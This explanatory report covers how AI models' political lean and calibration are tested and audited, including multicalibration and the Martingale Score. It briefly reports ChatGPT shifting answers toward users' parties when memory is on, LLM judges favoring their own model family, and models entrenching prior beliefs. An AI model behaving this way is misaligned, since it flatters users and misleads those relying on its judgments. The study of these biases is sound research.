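In June 2026, *The Washington Post* used the questions from Hall's study to test newer models. It sorted their answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but more of its one-sided answers leaned left than right. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

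The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level. A critic who repeated the test with two of the models found that these instructions greatly affected the results.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
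| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The critic counted a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. One fringe question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so a model that opposes conquest isn't taking the Democrats' side.

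But a model could always mention both sides and still always recommend the left-wing policy, as another participant in the debate pointed out. When the critic had other models also look for a preference, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions leaned at least somewhat left, compared with 30% of Claude's. The Post seems to have found a real lean but exaggerated how one-sided the models are in ordinary use.

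The critic also objected that the evidence on some questions favors one side. For example, there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, so skepticism about tariffs needn't be left-wing. This is a fair objection to counting every one-sided answer as bias, but neither the Post's test nor the critic's version can show how much of the lean the evidence explains. Removing fringe questions doesn't help, because views are classed as fringe by how few people hold them, not by how weak the evidence for them is. A factual question on which each party firmly believes its own answer would stay in the test even if the evidence overwhelmingly supported one of them.

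Another possible standard is the political center. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before Sweden's election. The researchers compared the texts with the parties' positions and found that most models usually ended up near the middle. Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. But moderate opinions are political positions too, as Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) notes. On factual questions, a centrist answer isn't especially likely to be accurate, because the midpoint between a true answer and a false one is usually false.

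### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US procurement

US government agencies must now ask for both accuracy and neutrality when they buy language models. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies guidance on the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

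A calibrated answer about warming seems to satisfy both principles, because it is truthful about the evidence and reporting a lopsided finding doesn't in itself build in a partisan judgment. But the guidance doesn't rank the principles or explain what to do if an official thinks an accurate answer is partisan. Its one comment on their relative importance is that truth-seeking will probably matter more for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, where hardly anyone would expect the two principles to conflict.

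The testing methods could create a conflict that the principles don't. Agencies must request basic documents, such as a model's usage policy and a summary of its training and risks. They may also request the results of bias tests, and the guidance gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. A company that wants to sell to the government therefore has a reason to score well on such pairs, including any where the evidence favors one side. The guidance tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the company refuses to correct a violation.

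Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) required the department's contracting staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The guidance does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

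### How developers rank accuracy and balance

Under Anthropic's published rules, Claude should be accurate "when asked about any topic", but should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Both rules apply to inheritance tax, but the second mostly doesn't apply to the causes of global warming. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigor, a principle it attributes to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. Equal rigor is compatible with calibration, because equally rigorous analyses can reach very different conclusions. Anthropic's test would fit these rules better if it compared the rigor of two answers instead of the strength of their evidence.

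OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules by five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule, a user can explicitly override a user-level default, and context alone can override a guideline. The blogger thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version placed both "Assume an objective point of view" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" at the user level, so neither outranked the other.

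The same version made expressing uncertainty only a guideline, so one of the most important rules for calibration was among the easiest to override. A user who asks for a short, confident answer might get one without a warning that the evidence is weak. Omitting the warning could suit someone writing a debate speech, but it would be a poor default for fact-checking.

The October 2025 version also states that personalization in products such as ChatGPT should never override anything above a guideline. If objectivity is still a user-level rule, ChatGPT shouldn't become more partisan because it remembers a user's politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the midterm elections with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's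 party by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

The shift was small. The judges, two AI models, found that ChatGPT recommended how to vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. It is reasonable for ChatGPT to choose different facts for a farmer and a nurse because it remembers their interests. But a user's party is not evidence about what a candidate has promised, and a test that starts every conversation without memory would not detect the shift.

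## How to tell bias from a calibrated difference

Suppose two judges each assess one documented claim from A and one from B. The first, the calibrated fact-checker, gives A's claim a 90% chance of being true and B's claim 50%. The second starts from the same priors but trusts B's documents less, so she multiplies her odds by 3 instead of 9 when a document comes from B. She arrives at 90% and 25%. Only the second judge is biased, though B's publicist will accuse both.

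### Auditing the two judges

Auditors learn more by asking each judge for a probability before and after she sees the document, and calculating how much her odds changed, than by comparing only the final answers. Both judges believe A more than B, so auditors who compare only final answers will suspect both. The calibrated judge multiplies her odds by 9 for both sources, while the other multiplies hers by 9 for A and by 3 for B.

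That difference is bias only if B's documents are as informative as A's. If B sometimes forged documents, 3 might be the right number, and the judge who used 9 would be too trusting. To find out, the auditors have to check how often the claims were true. Half of B's documented claims are true, so 50% is right and 25% is too low. The auditors wouldn't need to check all 180. If 25% were right, ten or more of 20 claims would be true only 1.4% of the time, so finding ten would be strong evidence that 25% is too low. Eight claims would be too few, because four or more would be true 11% of the time even if 25% were right.

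As in a swap test, the 25% could also come from a judge who underrates B's record, giving B's claims a prior of 3.6% and then correctly multiplying the odds by 9.

| Audit | Calibrated judge | Judge who discounts B's documents | Judge who underrates B's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same final answer for A and B? | no, 90% and 50% | no, 90% and 25% | no, 90% and 25% |
| Documents move the odds equally? | yes, 9 and 9 | no, 9 and 3 | yes, 9 and 9 |
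| Prior for B matches its record of 10%? | yes | yes | no, 3.6% |
| Documented claims true as often as stated? | yes | not for B | not for B |

Auditors can find both biased judges by checking outcomes, but they need the middle two rows to tell which judge has to reconsider how she reads B's documents and which has to look up B's record.

Researchers can run the odds audit on a language model if they know the correct likelihood ratios. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, with models that played repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. The researchers knew how likely each type was to make each move, so they could calculate how far each move should shift the logarithm of the odds and compare that with the actual shift in the model's beliefs. A slope of 1 in this comparison means that beliefs move as far as they should, on average.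 A judge who always multiplied the odds by 3 instead of 9 would have a slope of 0.5, because the logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9. The researchers used a simple statistical model called a probe to decode Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs from its internal activity. These beliefs began with a slope of about 1 but shifted less in response to new moves as the game went on.

### Calibration in many groups at once

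A judge can be calibrated for each source and still be unfair to people within it, like the bank that estimated risk from applicants' neighborhoods and ignored their incomes. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration as a remedy, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. These groups might be defined by every combination of up to four attributes, such as a claim's source, topic, author and date.

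The collection can't include every possible group, since that would require perfect prediction. To show where to stop, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The forecaster could reply that nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance.

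Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold a judge responsible for exactly those groups that someone could efficiently identify from the data at hand. B's sports claims are such a group, so B's publicist is not in the mayor's position when he complains about them. He is in the mayor's position when he complains that B's true claims get a lower average probability than A's, because the the judge can't efficiently identify the true claims from that data.

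Their method starts with the judge's probabilities and a sample of checked claims. A program looks for a group and a confidence level at which the stated probability differs from the share of true claims. It corrects the probability for those claims and repeats the search until no large gap remains. For the judge who discounts B's documents, the program would raise B's documented claims from 25% to 50%, which would lower her Brier score from 0.078 to 0.072. If it could also use the topic, it would raise B's documented sports claims to 93% and lower B's other documented claims to 30%. Her score would then fall to 0.064, so even the calibrated fact-checker would benefit.

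Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied the idea to language models' answers in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). A model might be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, and the two errors could cancel out overall. Questions don't arrive sorted into groups, so the researchers clustered similar ones or asked a model yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it involved mathematics.

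Errors can also cancel within a single topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* gives an example from computer security. A predictor rated a group of answers 70 to 80% likely to be right, and about 75% were, so it seemed calibrated. But only 50% were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic, instead of by topic alone, lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15% on four sets of questions.

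Multicalibration can also separate bias from a justified preference when a swap test can't. Companies often use a language model to judge which of two answers a person would prefer, and these judges tend to favor longer answers. Testers can't just swap the lengths, and a longer answer may be better. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore counts a judge as biased towards long answers only if its confidence in them differs from how often people prefer them. It applies the same standard to two other known biases, which favor answers in a certain position and answers from the judge's own model family.

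The researchers corrected one such judge on five sets of comparisons, without specifying in the correction program which groups to check. The median calibration error fell by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The judge also agreed with people more often, by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying the three kinds of group reduced the errors further. But the standard is human preference, so if people overrate long answers, a corrected judge will too.

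Searching more groups makes it easier to find a real bias but also produces more false alarms. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 groups defined by a combination of four. An auditor who tested each at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 3,900 of them even if the judge were perfectly calibrated. Correcting these chance differences makes a judge worse. When Detommaso and colleagues tried a standard multicalibration algorithm, it had a worse Brier score on all six of their question sets than a simple method that ignored groups. They then changed the algorithm to correct larger sets of answers, skip very small ones and stop when results on held-back data no longer improved. The new version beat the simple method on five of the six, mostly by small margins.

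Auditors also need a trustworthy record of which claims were true. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address bias introduced during data analysis and set aside bias in the data. If an archive lists all of B's unconfirmed claims as false, a prior for B that is too low will pass a multicalibration audit. The checked claims must also resemble the ones the judge will face. A correction based on trivia questions may not work for politics, where people most often suspect bias and are least likely to agree on the answers.

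### Changes of mind that auditors can predict

Auditors can detect some biases without knowing which claims are true. *Martingale Score* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule Dorst applied to polarization, that a Bayesian's opinion shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. A quantity that follows this rule is called a martingale.

The judge who discounts B's documents breaks this rule. Of 1,000 claims from B, she assigns a probability of 25% to the 180 with a document and 1.2% to the 820 without one, for an average of 5.5% across all the claims. She started every claim at 10%, so examining the evidence lowers her estimate by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The calibrated judge assigns 50% and 1.2% to the same two groups, so her average stays at 10%. We can calculate both averages without knowing whether any of the claims are true.

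The Martingale Score measures this drift across many questions by fitting a straight line:

**change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error**

The score is the slope *M*, which should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low. For the judge who discounts B's documents, belief in A's claims starts at 50% and doesn't change on average, while belief in B's claims starts at 10% and falls by an average of 4.5 points. Her score is therefore 4.5 / 40, or about 0.11.

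He and colleagues calculated the score for six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, discussed opinions from a Reddit forum where people ask to have their minds changed, and decided whether a conference should accept research papers. Because models' own confidence figures are unreliable, another model, usually GPT-4o, read each model's reasoning and estimated a probability after every step.

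When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. With a score of 0.10, if a model starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another, the gap grows by an average of 5 points with each step. Telling models to question their initial views hardly helped: the average score across all tasks was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Having two copies of a model debate reduced the drift.

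In forecasting, where outcomes later became known, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. Step-by-step forecasts with a score of about 0.04 were less accurate than saying 50% every time. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for research papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

They interpret positive scores as entrenchment, a tendency to favor what one already believes. Priors that are too close to 50% could produce the same result. Suppose a judge gives a 70% prior to claims from a source that is right 90% of the time, and 30% to claims from one that is right 10% of the time. If she then weighs one document per claim correctly, with the usual likelihood ratio of 9, her average belief will move to 82% for the better source and 18% for the worse one. Her score will be 0.6 without any entrenchment. A model that opens with a cautious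 sentence and then takes a firmer position could look entrenched for a similar reason.

A score of zero isn't proof of good judgment either, because a judge who never changes her mind will get one. The score can also miss drift that depends on the source. The colleague who ignores sources starts every claim at 30%, so there is no slope to measure. But after he looks for documents, his average rises to 42% for A's claims and falls to 18% for B's. Auditors can catch this by averaging the changes separately for each source. They also have to include the claims for which nobody found a document. If they show a judge only supporting evidence, her beliefs should rise on average, so auditors can't tell from the rise whether she is biased.

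### Reading the evidence before the name

A judge can also try to prevent the bias by asking herself how she would have rated the same study if it had found the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found in *Considering the opposite* that this kind of exercise worked better than an appeal to fairness, both when people weighed evidence on social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers sometimes told people directly to consider the opposite and sometimes gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

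The judge who discounts B's documents could ask how much the same document would have changed her odds if A had sent it. If she would have multiplied them by 9, but multiplied them by only 3 for B, she needs a reason for the difference that concerns the document. B's poor record isn't such a reason, because her prior already includes it and she would be counting it twice.

The technique may work partly by making people less decisive. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people might split the difference between their first answer and its opposite, or become less certain and choose something near the middle. A fact-checker who did either would move A's documented claims from 90% towards 50% and lose accuracy. She can reduce this risk by asking the question about the weight of the document instead of the probability of the claim.

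Forensic scientists have a stricter method for keeping outside information from affecting how they read evidence. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be faint or contain DNA from several people, so the analyst can't always tell whether a peak on the chart is a real genetic marker or noise. An analyst who has seen the suspect's profile may be quicker to accept peaks that match it. In sequential unmasking, which a group of scientists proposed for DNA work in 2008, the analyst records what the sample shows before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions let the analyst revise the first reading but require a record of what changed.

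A fact-checking model could work in a similar way:

1. The model reads the claim and the document with the source's name removed. It estimates how often such a document would exist if the claim were true and if it were false, for example 90% and 10%.
2. The system takes the prior from the source's checked record, without using the document. For B this is 10%.
3. The model learns the source. It can revise its estimates for the document, but it has to give a reason other than the source's overall record.
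4. A program multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio once.

The system would then give all three parts. For B's claim, it could report that a tenth of B's checked claims were true, that a document like this is nine times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, and that the claim is therefore 50% likely. Like the two-stage method for questions about group differences, this procedure requires the model to determine whether the source matters before it answers.

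The third step is necessary because blinding can hide relevant facts. A memo about a bribe is stronger evidence if it comes from the builder's own accountant than from a competitor, and a model can't account for that difference without the names. The model might also receive evidence that B's publicist had searched five archives and sent the only document he found. It could then reduce the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2.4 and report a probability of 21%, along with the reason. The publicist would then know what he could dispute, such as the number of archives. If the model cut the ratio to 3 without a reason, readers could see that the change was unexplained.

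Bias could still return at this step if the model found reasons to revise B's documents more readily than A's. Auditors could use paired prompts to show it the same document under each name and compare the revisions. Removing the name may not fully blind the model, which might recognize B from the writing style or a story it saw in training.

### When a model's probabilities don't fit together

These audits all rely on the probabilities a judge states. If a model's probabilities contradict one another, auditors may find a bias that isn't there or miss one that is. Filbry and colleagues looked for contradictions using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a claim is true and a 50% chance that it is false. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 50 cents for one worth a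 dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if the model buys both, it will spend $1.10 to get back a dollar.

Such contradictions were much rarer within one conversation than across several. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, contradicted itself in only one of 30 scenarios when it could see its earlier answers. Thirty scenarios are too few to show that such a model is always coherent, and a coherent model can still be wrong about B's record.

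Small contradictions in a model's answers can greatly change the result of the odds audit. Suppose a model always gives B's documented claim a probability of 50%, but its prior for the claim varies between 5% and 15% from one conversation to the next. Auditors who divide the posterior odds by the prior odds will conclude that the document multiplied the odds by 19 when the prior was 5% and by 5.7 when it was 15%. They could mistake this for a difference in how the model treats sources. To avoid that, they should ask for each probability many times and compare averages, or collect the prior and the posterior in the same conversation.

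Blind reading makes this harder because the simplest way to hide the source is to use a separate conversation. The four-step procedure partly avoids the problem by revealing the source later in the same conversation and leaving the multiplication to a program. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs across conversations, and a fact-checking system could do the same for its priors.

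A model's stated probabilities may also omit some of what it has worked out. In four of five tasks, Sobotka and colleagues found that their probes identified hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the model did when asked. The exception was a task for which they couldn't train an ordinary probe. Auditors can't simply replace a model's answers with a probe's, though, because a probe may pick up information that the model never uses.

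The models in these games also often failed to act on their beliefs. In one game, choosing the best move given the beliefs the probes decoded would have earned more than the models' own play about 95% of the time. The models also failed to make full use of the beliefs they stated. A fact-checking model could fail in the same way if it correctly assigned a probability of 90% to a claim from A but labeled the claim "unproven" when the threshold was 80%. Auditors who looked only at the probabilities would miss this, so they also have to check that each published verdict follows from the probability and the threshold.
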